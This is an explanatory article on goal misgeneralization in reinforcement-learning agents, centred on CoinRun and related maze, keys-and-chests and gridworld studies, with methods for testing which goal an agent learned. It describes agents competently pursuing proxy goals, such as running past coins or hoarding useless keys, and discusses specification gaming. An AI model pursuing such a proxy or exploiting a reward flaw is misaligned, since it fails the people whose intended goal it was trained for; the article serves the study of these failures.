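# Spurious correlations in reinforcement-learning agents and methods for recovering the intended goal

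## What goes wrong in CoinRun

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. The designer writes the reward so that the agent earns it by doing what the designer wants. In some training environments, another feature always accompanies the rewarded goal. The agent can then earn full reward by following that feature, and it may keep following the feature where it no longer leads to the reward. A correlation that holds in the training data but not in the task itself is called spurious. The usual test case is a small video game called CoinRun.

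Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) at OpenAI introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. It is a much simplified platform game in the style of *Sonic the Hedgehog*. The character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between that kill the character on contact. The only reward is a fixed amount for touching the coin. A level ends when the character dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. Later experiments mostly use the version that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) released as part of Procgen, a suite of 16 games, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. In that version, the obstacles are stationary saws, pacing enemies and chasms. At each step the agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour image and picks one of 15 actions.

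Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels of CoinRun. The coin was worth 10 points and always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agents learned to cross the levels well. The researchers then moved the coin to a random reachable spot and tested the agents without further training. The agents still crossed the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end.

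*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) collects further examples of such failures from several domains. Its companion website, of the same name, has hand-picked videos of a CoinRun agent that dodges every monster, reaches the end of the level, and stays there until time runs out, for a reward of zero. An agent that ignores coins still touches a fair number of them by accident, because they often lie on the path to the right, so a count of coins alone can make the agent look better than it is.

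### Policy, reward and return

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each available action in every state of the game. In CoinRun, the policy is a neural network that takes the image as input. A reward function assigns a number to each step of play. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) uses "goal" and "reward function" interchangeably, so the goal "get the coin" is a function that gives a positive reward when the character touches the coin and zero otherwise.

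The return is the total reward from an episode, with later rewards counting for a little less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor just below 1, which Langosco and colleagues set to 0.999. A coin worth 10 therefore adds about 8.2 to the return if the agent reaches it at step 200 and about 6.1 at step 500, so the agent has a mild incentive to hurry. The best policy for a given reward function is the one with the highest average return.

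CoinRun generates its levels procedurally, building each one from a number called a seed. The generator varies the number and type of platform sections, the positions of crates, and the position and type of obstacles. There are about four billion seeds, so an agent can face a new level in every episode and cannot rely on memorized moves. In the 2018 experiments, agents trained on only 100 levels succeeded on 99.4% of those levels but on 66.6% of new ones. Agents with an unlimited supply of training levels succeeded on 98.3% of new ones.

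By the standard of the time, that last figure meant the game was solved. But Cobbe and colleagues drew their training and test levels from the same generator, which always put the coin at the far right, so an agent that pursued coins and an agent that merely ran right would have received the same score. Telling them apart requires a distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent trained on and the ones it meets later. Moving the coin is a fairly small shift, since the saws, enemies and chasms stay as they were.

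The training algorithm in these experiments is Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO. It trains two components side by side. The actor is the policy itself. The critic takes the same image and outputs an estimate of the return still to come. Training repeats a short cycle:

1. The current actor plays a few hundred steps in many copies of the game at once.
2. PPO compares the rewards that followed each action with what the critic had estimated.
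3. Actions that turned out better than the estimate become more probable, and actions that turned out worse become less so. A limit on the size of each update keeps the new policy close to the old one (hence "proximal").
4. PPO also adjusts the critic, so that its estimates come closer to the returns that actually followed.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents whose actor and critic share one image-processing network. The agents have no memory and see one frame at a time. Training took 200 million steps, or roughly 30 hours on a single graphics processor.

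Reward affects the actor only through the training updates. The actor receives the image as input, but not the score, and its weights stay fixed after training. When the agent runs past a coin in a test level, it gets no signal that it missed the reward, so it will run past the next one too.

### The intended goal and the proxy goal

The intended goal, R, is the reward function that the designer wants the agent to pursue. In CoinRun, R gives reward when the agent first gets the coin. The proxy goal, R', is a different reward function that calls for the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere. Here, R' gives reward when the agent first reaches the right-hand end of the level. The coin is at the right-hand end in the training levels, so R and R' give reward at the same moment in every episode, and more training on such levels cannot favour one over the other. Which one the trained agent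 follows depends on what is easier to learn with the network and training algorithm used.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, give a compact definition of the resulting failure. An agent with policy π undergoes goal misgeneralization if there is some reward function R' such that:

- on the training levels, π behaves approximately like the best policy for R' and also like the best policy for R;
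- on the test levels, π behaves approximately like the best policy for R', which there differs from the best policy for R.

In a test level with the coin on a ledge halfway along, the best policy for R goes to the ledge, while the best policy for R' takes the quickest safe route to the far wall. The CoinRun agent takes the route to the wall, as it did throughout training, when the same route also led to the coin.

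The definition concerns behaviour and does not require the network to contain anything like a stored goal. "Pursues the proxy goal" is shorthand for "acts as the best policy for R' would act". Read literally, the definition is too broad, because for any policy one can invent a reward function that rewards exactly the actions the policy takes. An agent that played well in training and then walked into the first chasm on every test level would qualify, with an R' that rewards walking into chasms. The informal wording around the definition excludes this case by requiring that the agent "continues to act capably". Langosco and colleagues also have a more elaborate definition, intended to make the notion of capable, goal-directed action precise. The simple version is enough for CoinRun, because "reach the right-hand end" is a natural goal and not one invented afterwards to fit the agent's behaviour.

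### Incompetence and badly written rewards

An agent can also fail in a new environment because it lacks the skill to get through it. Langosco and colleagues count these capability failures, in which the agent dies or gets stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, separately from goal misgeneralization, in which it misses the coin but reaches the end. The 2018 agents trained on only 100 levels had capability failures. They failed to reach the coin a third of the time, even though it was in its usual place.

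The distinction matters because fixing one failure may not fix the other. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates this with an agent that plans ahead using learned models of how the world changes and of reward. Improving the first model should make the agent less clumsy. But if the reward model has a systematic bias, the same improvement can make matters worse, because the agent plans more skilfully towards the wrong thing. The PPO agents in CoinRun do not plan explicitly, so the argument applies to them only by analogy, but a modest version of it does hold. An agent that gets better at dodging saws will survive longer as it moves right and will bump into more coins. Its success rate, the share of test levels in which it gets the coin, will rise even though its goal has not changed.

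Langosco and colleagues argue that an incompetent agent risks causing accidents, while an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, although the worst outcome in CoinRun is a missed coin.

Specification gaming, as Shah and colleagues call it, is a different problem, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the designer's reward function. If the designer had written "10 points for touching the right-hand wall", an agent that ran past the coin to the wall would score very well. In the actual experiment, the reward function is correct. It rewards only getting the coin, in both the training and test levels, so an agent that runs past the coin scores poorly. In a footnote, Langosco and colleagues describe a practical check, which is to score the unwanted behaviour with the original reward function. A high score suggests that the reward function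 is flawed, while a low score from an otherwise capable agent suggests that the agent learned the wrong goal.

### From benchmark to breakthrough claim

OpenAI built CoinRun to measure overfitting, which was its main use for the first few years. The experiment with the moved coin appeared in a 2021 preprint, which used the term "objective robustness failure". For the 2022 conference paper, the authors adopted the term "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues, partly to avoid confusion with badly written rewards. The paper also reports the same kind of failure in other games, including a maze where the agent heads for the corner that used to hold the cheese.

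In 2023 Aligned AI, a start-up in Oxford, announced that it had solved the CoinRun problem with a proprietary method called ACE. Kahn (2023) brought the claim to a wide audience in the *Fortune* article *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, which described ACE as an "algorithm for concept extraction". In the developers' technical paper, by Armstrong and colleagues, ACE stands for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation", so both terms refer to the same method.

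The developers' term, "extrapolation", is more informative than "extraction", which suggests pulling out a concept already present in the data or the network. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes taking a concept that people defined in one setting and extending it to a new setting while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. For example, doctors once defined death as the stopping of the heart, which worked because the other signs of death accompanied it. Then surgeons learned to stop and restart a heart, so these signs no longer always occurred together, and doctors had to base the definition on the brain instead. Franklin and colleagues call this kind of separation "model splintering" and list CoinRun among the cases. In training, getting the coin and reaching the end of the level happened together, but this changed when the coin was moved. An agent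 that extrapolated well would still try to get the coin in the new levels.

### Four kinds of extra information

Since the rewarded training levels fit R and R' equally well, anything that favours R has to come from somewhere else. Remedies differ a great deal in what they ask for:

- No extra information. The designer changes the network or the training algorithm and hopes that the new agent leans towards R of its own accord. Langosco and colleagues point out that, with training levels like CoinRun's, goal misgeneralization is unavoidable if those leanings do not match the designer's intention.
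- Unlabelled levels. The agent can observe or explore levels with the coin in other places but receives no reward there. Such levels reveal that the coin and the right-hand end can come apart. They do not reveal which of the two the designer cares about.
- Answers from a person or a model. The agent, or the training process, puts a question to someone who knows the intended goal. It might ask which of two pictures shows success, or what the best action would be in an unfamiliar situation.
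- Rewarded distinguishing levels. A distinguishing level is one in which pursuing the proxy goal earns less intended reward than the best policy would, such as a level with the coin on that halfway ledge. If the agent trains there with the true reward, running right no longer pays in full.

Rewarded distinguishing levels help the most but are often the hardest to obtain. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose method depends on these levels, do not require the designer to know the proxy goal in advance or be able to identify the levels. They do assume that training can access such levels, for instance through a simulator, and that the reward in them is reliable. They concede that the reward may be unreliable in practice, because designers are likely to have specified it carelessly for rare corner cases.

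Methods can also combine these sources. The main ACE agent used unlabelled levels, and then a person chose once between two candidate goals. The paper's abstract describes it as using "no new reward information" in the new environment, which is accurate about reward but omits the person's choice. Its success rate is therefore not directly comparable with that of an agent that had no help, or one that trained with reward on levels with randomly placed coins.

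## Why agents learn the wrong goal

A short argument shows why more training on the usual CoinRun levels cannot make an agent prefer the coin to the right-hand end. It does not depend on the details of the game or the network:

1. Suppose that R and R' give the same reward for every step the agent takes in training.
2. Imagine two designers, one who wants R and one who wants R'. Each runs the same training algorithm on the same levels, starting from the same random seed.
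3. Both runs start with the same policy, so the first batch of play is the same in both. The rewards are also the same, so the algorithm makes the same update. That makes the second batch the same, and so on until training ends.
4. Both designers therefore get the same policy.
5. In a level where no policy is best for both R and R', this policy must fall short for at least one of the designers.

Training for longer only adds more batches on which R and R' agree. A different network or algorithm may change which of the two the agent pursues, but a designer who intended the other would still be disappointed. For example, an agent that always went for the coin would fail a designer who wanted it to reach the end of the level and had put a coin there as decoration.

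An agent can learn the wrong goal even if the proxy and intended rewards differ at some steps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every best policy for the proxy reward R' is also a best policy for the intended reward R. Training on such a level does not correct an agent that already maximizes the proxy reward. Levels where the goals conflict can correct it, but a few of them among many thousands may have too little effect on the average return to matter.

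None of this guarantees that an agent will learn the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues describe how two settings of a network's weights can do equally well in training but behave differently afterwards. Which setting training finds depends partly on chance, for instance on the initial weights, and partly on inductive biases, the tendencies of the network and training algorithm towards some solutions over others.

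### Inferring a reward from behaviour

A similar ambiguity was already known in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer watches an agent that acts well and tries to work out its reward function. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two reasons why the observer may fail.

Representational unidentifiability is mostly a matter of units. In their setting, an agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states behaves exactly like one with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, whatever the environment. No observation can tell these reward functions apart, but nobody needs to. (Adding a constant is less innocent in a game like CoinRun, where the episode ends at the coin. A bonus for every step would give the agent a reason to dawdle.)

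Experimental unidentifiability is more serious. It occurs when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in the one the observer watched. Amin and Singh show that the observer can remove this ambiguity by watching the agent in more environments. A few well-chosen environments are enough if the observer can choose how actions lead from state to state.

Langosco and colleagues attribute goal misgeneralization to experimental unidentifiability, because the agent meets situations that distinguish R from R' only after training. In Amin and Singh's setting, an observer infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. An extra environment helps the observer because the agent acts on its true reward function there, so its behaviour reveals that function. An unlabelled CoinRun level doesn't provide this information because it includes no demonstration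 of the right behaviour.

### Two conditions that are not enough

Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, the training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in a new environment. Otherwise, the agent tends to memorize sequences of moves and later fails through incompetence. Second, there must be a proxy goal that correlates with the intended goal in training but not in the new environment.

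CoinRun met both conditions, but it would also have met them if the agents had learned to seek coins. Langosco and colleagues consider the conditions weak, since almost every real-world problem requires diverse training and complex environments are full of proxies. They think the outcome depends mostly on inductive biases. They expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, either because the proxy's features are simpler or suit the network better, or because the proxy is denser, meaning the agent encounters it more often.

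"Move right" looks easy by these standards. It helps at nearly every step of a level, while the coin matters only at the end, and an agent can earn full reward in training without learning to recognize the coin. But the biases can be hard to guess in advance. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents, the actor and the critic learned different proxies. The actor kept moving right, while the critic gave its highest value estimates to positions next to the end wall.

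### Simpler features

Researchers had described a similar preference in image classifiers before the experiment with the moved coin. Two commonly cited papers from 2020 are *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, by Harshay Shah and colleagues (not the Shah of *Goal Misgeneralization*), and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, by Geirhos and colleagues. In a typical case, a classifier has to tell water birds from land birds. Most water birds in the training photographs have water behind them, so the network can do well by relying on the background, and it then fails on a water bird standing on land.

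*Sometimes less is more* (2026) uses two terms from earlier work by Hermann and colleagues. A feature's predictivity is the share of training examples in which it matches the correct label. Its availability is how easily a network can extract and use it. In CoinRun, the coin and the right-hand end predict the reward equally well, so the agent's preference for one over the other must come from a difference in availability.

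Availability is harder to define, and researchers have proposed several measures of it. Some call a feature simple if it varies slowly across the input (low frequency), some if it depends on only a few dimensions of the input, and some if a linear classifier can decode it from the untrained network. Without such a measure, the explanation is circular, because "simple" just means "whatever the network learned".

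Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a measure that leads to testable predictions. They treat a trained network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training labels. The description has two parts, the model itself and the corrections needed where the model predicts badly:

total cost = L + N × D

L is the length of the model in bits, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits needed per example because of the model's errors. In practice, Marty and colleagues estimate L from how many examples a network needs to learn the feature, so a feature counts as simple if a network learns it from few examples.

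A model based on a shortcut has a small L and a larger D. A model based on the intended feature has a larger L and a smaller D. The shortcut gives the shorter description until N reaches

N* = (L_intended − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_intended)

If the intended feature takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per example, the network should use the shortcut with fewer than 10,000 examples and the intended feature with more.

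Marty and colleagues tested predictions of how much training data networks need before they switch from relying on one feature to another. They trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5, in images where the colour of the digit also hinted at the answer. When the colour was a less reliable hint, the networks stopped relying on it with less data. More data did not always help, though. In another version, the images had complicated but highly predictive watermarks. The networks relied on the digit at intermediate amounts of data, then switched to the watermarks as the data grew. Across the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

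The theory concerns labelled images, so it applies to CoinRun only by analogy. In the usual levels, the shortcut makes no errors, so D is the same for both models, the denominator is zero, and the switch never happens. This is the identification argument with an added preference for short descriptions, which determines which goal the agent learns.

The preference for simple features is partly a product of network design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) tests the effect of the activation function, the small non-linear step inside each artificial neuron, using images that join a handwritten digit to a more complex photograph. A network with the standard activation function, ReLU, relied mostly on the digit. Two other activation functions shifted the preference towards one half of the image or the other, although with enough training the network still came to rely mainly on the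 simple features. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarizes related work which found that networks with ReLU tend towards simple functions even when their weights are random. Designers can therefore change the preference to some extent, but they need to know which direction to shift it.

### Colour and shape in a maze

The features a network learns most easily may not be the ones a person would call simple. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The line appeared in a random place each time, so the agent couldn't identify it by position, but its colour and shape never changed. In the test mazes, they replaced it with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem).

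Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with the test that seemed to show such agents prefer colour to shape. The game shrinks its image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the red line vanish completely about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. The agent often could not have chosen the line because it could not see it.

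Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a smaller maze in which both objects stayed visible. Training took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. In the first experiment, they trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but when the researchers made the line green, many agents preferred the line.

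This happens because the agent receives each image as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can learn to find the yellow line in either the red or the green grid. If it uses the green grid, a green line looks like the goal and a red line does not, and the reverse is true if it uses the red grid. Which grid an agent uses varies with the random seed, but the textured backgrounds of the mazes may also affect it. Their colours are not spread evenly over the three grids, so an object can stand out more in one grid than in another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek believe this is why the red and green lines gave such different results, and the results were indeed much more alike on plain black backgrounds.

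The colour grids account for much, but not all, of the behaviour. On the black backgrounds, an agent's preference between a red and a green line explained 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained agents to reach a red line, which is visible in only one grid, and expected no goal misgeneralization. Yet when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, roughly half chose each, and the researchers could not explain why.

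In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents on objects with three colours and four shapes, then gave them a choice between pairs of objects. The agents tended to pursue objects with the same shape as their training goal more than objects with the same colour. The difference from the earlier result may be partly because the goals were red, blue or black, none of which mixes two colour grids as yellow does. Brown and Young used one type of network and trained each agent with a single seed, so their result, like the 89%, does not establish a general law.

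They also fitted a model that predicts these preferences from an agent's training. In its simplest form, after training on a goal g, the value the agent gives to another object x is proportional to

x · SSᵀg

where x and g are lists of the objects' features. The matrix S describes how quickly agents learn to value each feature and how much they confuse one feature with another. An object gains value to the extent that it resembles the goal in features the agent learns quickly. One set of 57 fitted numbers served for all 298 agents.

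Many of these agents trained on two goals in succession. The values they learned in the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents also learned less about the new feature. By analogy, a CoinRun agent that already runs right might be slow to learn about the coin, though Brown and Young did not test this. Order may have only a modest effect, since a version of their model that ignored order predicted the agents' choices almost as well.

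### When a means becomes an end

Langosco and colleagues' keys-and-chests experiment illustrates the effect of density. The agent moves through a maze collecting keys, each of which can open one chest, and earns reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes reversed this ratio, so half the keys were useless. The agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed their reward. Occasionally, an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

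PPO can produce this habit even though picking up a key gives no reward. In training, the agent usually opened a chest soon after picking up a key, so the critic's estimate of the return should rise when the agent gets a key. That rise affects the PPO update much as a reward would, making the actions that led to the key more probable.

The training rewards distinguish between keys and chests, so the identification argument does not apply here in its strict form. But the agent could do well in the training mazes without making that distinction, because a policy of "collect every key and visit some chests" earned a high return there.

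A language model can bring a similar habit from its earlier training. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that an agent navigating a grid picked up a useless key in 17% of runs, and suggests that it did so because keys usually mean progress in games.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, work out how costly such confusion can be. They study a somewhat different problem, in which the reward function itself gives credit for means. Designers sometimes add such credit on purpose, because frequent rewards speed up learning. Their example has three states:

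- A common state, worth 0, where each attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability ε.
- An instrumental state, worth −1, through which the agent must pass and where it can stay as long as it likes.
- A terminal goal, worth a large amount M, which sends the agent back to the common state.

Suppose M is 100 and ε is 1/100. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the reward function mistakenly assigns 5 to the instrumental state. Under this function, staying there earns 5 per step, while going round earns only about 1.03. The best policy is then to stay, which loses 1 per step under the true reward, the lowest average any policy can get.

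The error in the example is so harmful because the agent can rarely return to the real goal but can pursue the means to it without limit. Most keys in the maze are different, because they disappear once the agent collects them, so collecting too many only wastes time. The keys in the inventory display are more like the example, because they stay on the screen and an agent can chase them until the episode ends.

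Human feedback can also lead an agent to confuse means with ends. A person comparing two short clips of play may prefer the one that ends in a promising position, even if nothing rewarding has happened yet. A common method of learning rewards from such choices assumes that people compare only the rewards within the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of single steps, this method learns how promising each state is instead of how rewarding it is.

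### Did the agent make a mistake?

Judged only by its training data, the CoinRun agent did nothing wrong. "Go right" fits every episode it trained on and is arguably the simpler reading of them. No learner could have known from those levels that the designer cared about the coin. Marty and colleagues make a similar point about networks that memorize a small set of examples, calling memorization the "rational" solution when there are too few data to justify a more structured model. A person new to CoinRun would probably go for the coin because they have seen coins in other games.

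PPO adjusts weights until the reward stops improving. It doesn't compare two interpretations and pick the more plausible one, as the word "reading" suggests. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents all had the same task, yet some came to rely on red and others on green, and relying on either color doesn't follow from any sensible interpretation of the task.

The objection is weaker still where training did contain the missing information. In Monster Gridworld, one of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent earns reward for apples and loses reward when a monster hits it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters but earn no reward. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful, and then tested it on 200-step episodes. Late in the longer episodes, the agent had often destroyed all the monsters, but it kept collecting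 shields at the expense of apples. It had received reward for apples in training and never for a shield, so "collect shields" was a poor interpretation of the rewards, even though collecting them was a useful habit during training.

In another example from Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and its input included its past rewards. During training, it had a partner that always knew the order. When the agent was given a partner that visited them in the wrong order, it followed that partner from sphere to sphere while its total reward kept falling. The falling rewards were evidence that following the partner was the wrong goal, but training had never required the agent to use them.

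Training on longer episodes fixed the Monster Gridworld failure. Agents trained on 100-step episodes spent enough time without monsters to learn when to stop collecting shields, and they behaved almost identically to agents trained on the full 200 steps.

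## How to test which goal an agent has learned

To test for a wrong goal, researchers can list the features that accompanied the reward in training, then build levels in which those features no longer occur together. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a tall, left-facing wall. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent heading for such a wall would have behaved in the same way as one seeking the coin. So would an agent that simply moved right whenever it could. Moving the coin shows whether the agent seeks coins, but an agent that runs past the coin could be following either of the other two rules.

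A test level can also introduce unintended differences. Besides the red lines that vanished when the game shrank the image, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the yellow gem was a slightly different yellow from the line used in training, and that dead ends sometimes forced the agent to cross one object to reach the other. Their smaller maze has pure colours and no dead ends, and an episode ends at whichever object the agent reaches first.

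### The coin-blind baseline

To estimate how many coins an agent would touch by accident, Langosco and colleagues measured how often it touched an invisible coin in the test levels. This rate is the coin-blind baseline.

An agent can get the coin in most test levels without usually seeking it. In an invented example, an agent gets the coin in 70% of levels and the coin-blind baseline is 60%. The agent has gained only 10 of the 40 percentage points between ignoring the coin and always getting it. The baseline rises with an agent's skill at dodging obstacles, so it is best to measure it with the agent under test, on the same levels. For ACE, Armstrong and colleagues instead used a policy that moves right as the baseline.

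Testing on more levels makes the measured success rate more precise. With 100 levels, a success rate near 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is as large as the gain in the example. With 1,000 levels, the margin is about 3 points.

Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin slightly less often than would be expected of agents that ignored it, including those that had trained only with the coin at the end of the level. They may have had a weak tendency to go for the coin, or seeing it may have altered their path in some other way.

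Ramanauskas and Şimşek used the same idea when they put an invisible object in their maze along with the yellow line. The agent stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line. Given this baseline, they treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference for it rather than a strong but incomplete one.

### Deaths, stalls and missed coins

An agent that fails to get the coin may have died on the way. For each test level with a moved coin, it helps to record which of these happened:

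- The agent got the coin.
- It reached the right-hand end without the coin.
- It died before reaching either.
- It got stuck before reaching either, and time ran out.

Reaching the end without the coin is goal misgeneralization, while deaths and stalls are capability failures. In slides about their paper, Langosco and colleagues illustrate a capability failure by changing the contrast of the agent's input images.

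Score and episode length are not enough to sort these outcomes. An agent that runs past the coin and waits at the far wall until the episode times out has the same score and episode length as one that gets stuck behind a crate. An agent that runs past the coin and then falls into a chasm counts as a capability failure, although it had already ignored the coin. Recording the agent's position throughout the episode resolves both cases.

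Langosco and colleagues counted capability failures on the training levels, where the coin was usually at the end, and missed coins on the test levels. The advantage is that a wrong goal cannot explain a failure when the coin is in its usual place. But this method does not show how often the agent dies in the test levels, and the two rates can't be added together because they come from different levels.

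To check the agents' skill in both kinds of level, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured return on non-distinguishing levels, where the proxy and intended goals call for the same behaviour. They also scored the agents on the proxy goal in distinguishing levels, though they never trained on that score. An agent with a low intended return and a high proxy return is competent but has the wrong goal. If both returns are low, it may be incompetent. In the keys-and-chests game, they found it hard to write down a proxy goal, so they counted the keys in the agent's inventory instead. No distinguishing level had more than three reachable chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably collecting them for no purpose.

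Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured skill by episode length. A trained agent took 4 steps on average to reach an object, while an agent moving at random took 96. The average can be misleading when an agent solves most mazes quickly but gets stuck in the rest. Such an agent can have a median of 4 steps and a mean of 200, though Ramanauskas and Şimşek rarely saw this happen.

### Telling proxies apart

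Once it is clear that an agent competently ignores the coin, further levels can show what it follows instead. Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The three candidate rules predict different behaviour:

| Rule | Coin on a ledge halfway along | End wall that the agent can pass through |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Goes to the ledge | Goes wherever the coin is |
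| Reach the wall | Runs past the coin and stops at the wall | Stops at the wall or returns to it |
| Move right | Runs past the coin as far as it can | Runs through the wall |

The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and ran through it every time, so the true rate at which it does this is probably above 97%. This behavior fits the goal "move right" and rules out "reach the wall" for this agent. In ordinary levels, "move right" and "reach the right-hand end" are equivalent, so either adequately describes the proxy goal there.

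With more features, the number of comparisons grows quickly. Brown and Young tested their maze agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and counted separately the episodes in which the agent reached neither object. They then checked whether the choices were consistent enough to summarize with one score per object, using the formula

P(agent prefers A to B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

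where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, giving 0.5 when the scores are equal. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the held-out pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly coherent, even though they had never trained on most of these objects.

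These results apply only to the agents that the researchers tested. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the random seed, and exactly one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Anyone who retrains an agent with a new seed should test it again.

### The critic's proxy

The critic, which estimates future return, can also learn the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

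In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin lay in training. The actor still moved the agent through the wall as the estimate fell. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

The actor and critic can disagree because the actor doesn't use the critic's output when it chooses an action. Training episodes also ended as soon as the agent touched the coin, so the actor never had to learn to stop at the wall.

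The actor and critic also have different tasks. The critic has to predict how soon the reward will come, and a wall at the end of every level is a good sign that the reward is near. The actor has to choose the next move, which in most places is to the right. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The actor needs information only about whether the current part is defective. To predict the total reward, the critic also needs the number of parts left.

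Garcin and colleagues gave the actor and critic separate image-processing networks and trained them with PPO on Procgen games. Compared with a shared network, the actor's network held 23% more information about which action the agent had just taken, and the critic's held 48% less. The critic's network held 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, while the actor's held 20% less. Langosco and colleagues' agents had a shared network, so these figures don't apply to them directly. But each agent's actor and critic had their own layers on top of that network and could use its features differently.

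Langosco and colleagues warn that goal misgeneralization could occur even if the critic had learned the true values, so finding that the critic values coins correctly would not prove that the actor seeks them.

Langosco and colleagues also tried attribution maps, which colour each pixel according to how much a small change in it would change the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The direction of the effect was hard to interpret, and saws sometimes seemed to raise the estimate, so they looked only at the size of the effect. From the maps alone, the wall appeared to matter more than the coin, but they couldn't rule out that the coin mattered somewhat. The comparison with and without a coin gave a clearer answer because it tested the coin's effect directly.

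### Agents and devices

The tests so far rely on a person to judge whether behaviour looks purposeful. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization replaces that judgement with a calculation from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. The calculation compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions in an episode. An "agent" acts to reach some goal. A "device" follows a fixed rule for reacting to its surroundings, such as "turn when there is a wall in front". The probability of the trajectory under each explanation is an average over many possible goals or rules:

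p_agt(τ) = Σ η(R) × p(τ | R), summed over reward functions R

p_dev(τ) = Σ η(d) × p(τ | d), summed over devices d

Here η is the weight given to each goal or rule before seeing the trajectory. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little intended reward in the new environment and p_agt is greater than p_dev on average. The same calculation gives a probability for each possible goal, so it can indicate which goal the policy pursues.

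Langosco and colleagues tried this in a 20 by 20 grid. They treated every accessible square as an equally likely goal and assumed that an agent usually takes a shortest path but sometimes makes mistakes. They assumed that a device reacts only to its last move and the type of square in front of it. They generated the trajectories with simple rules rather than trained networks. To imitate goal misgeneralization, they moved the goal and generated shortest paths to its old position.

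For these paths, the negative natural logarithm of the probability was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation. The likelihood ratio is therefore

p_agt / p_dev = e^(−14.1) / e^(−30) = e^15.9 ≈ 8 million

If the agent and device explanations were equally likely beforehand, the policy is almost certainly an agent. It also failed to reach the intended goal, so it meets the definition. Another policy moved at random until it happened on a memorized route. Its figures were 72 and 69, which are evidence for the device explanation, and its probability of being an agent was just under 7%. A policy that always found the moved goal also counted as an agent, but it earned the intended reward.

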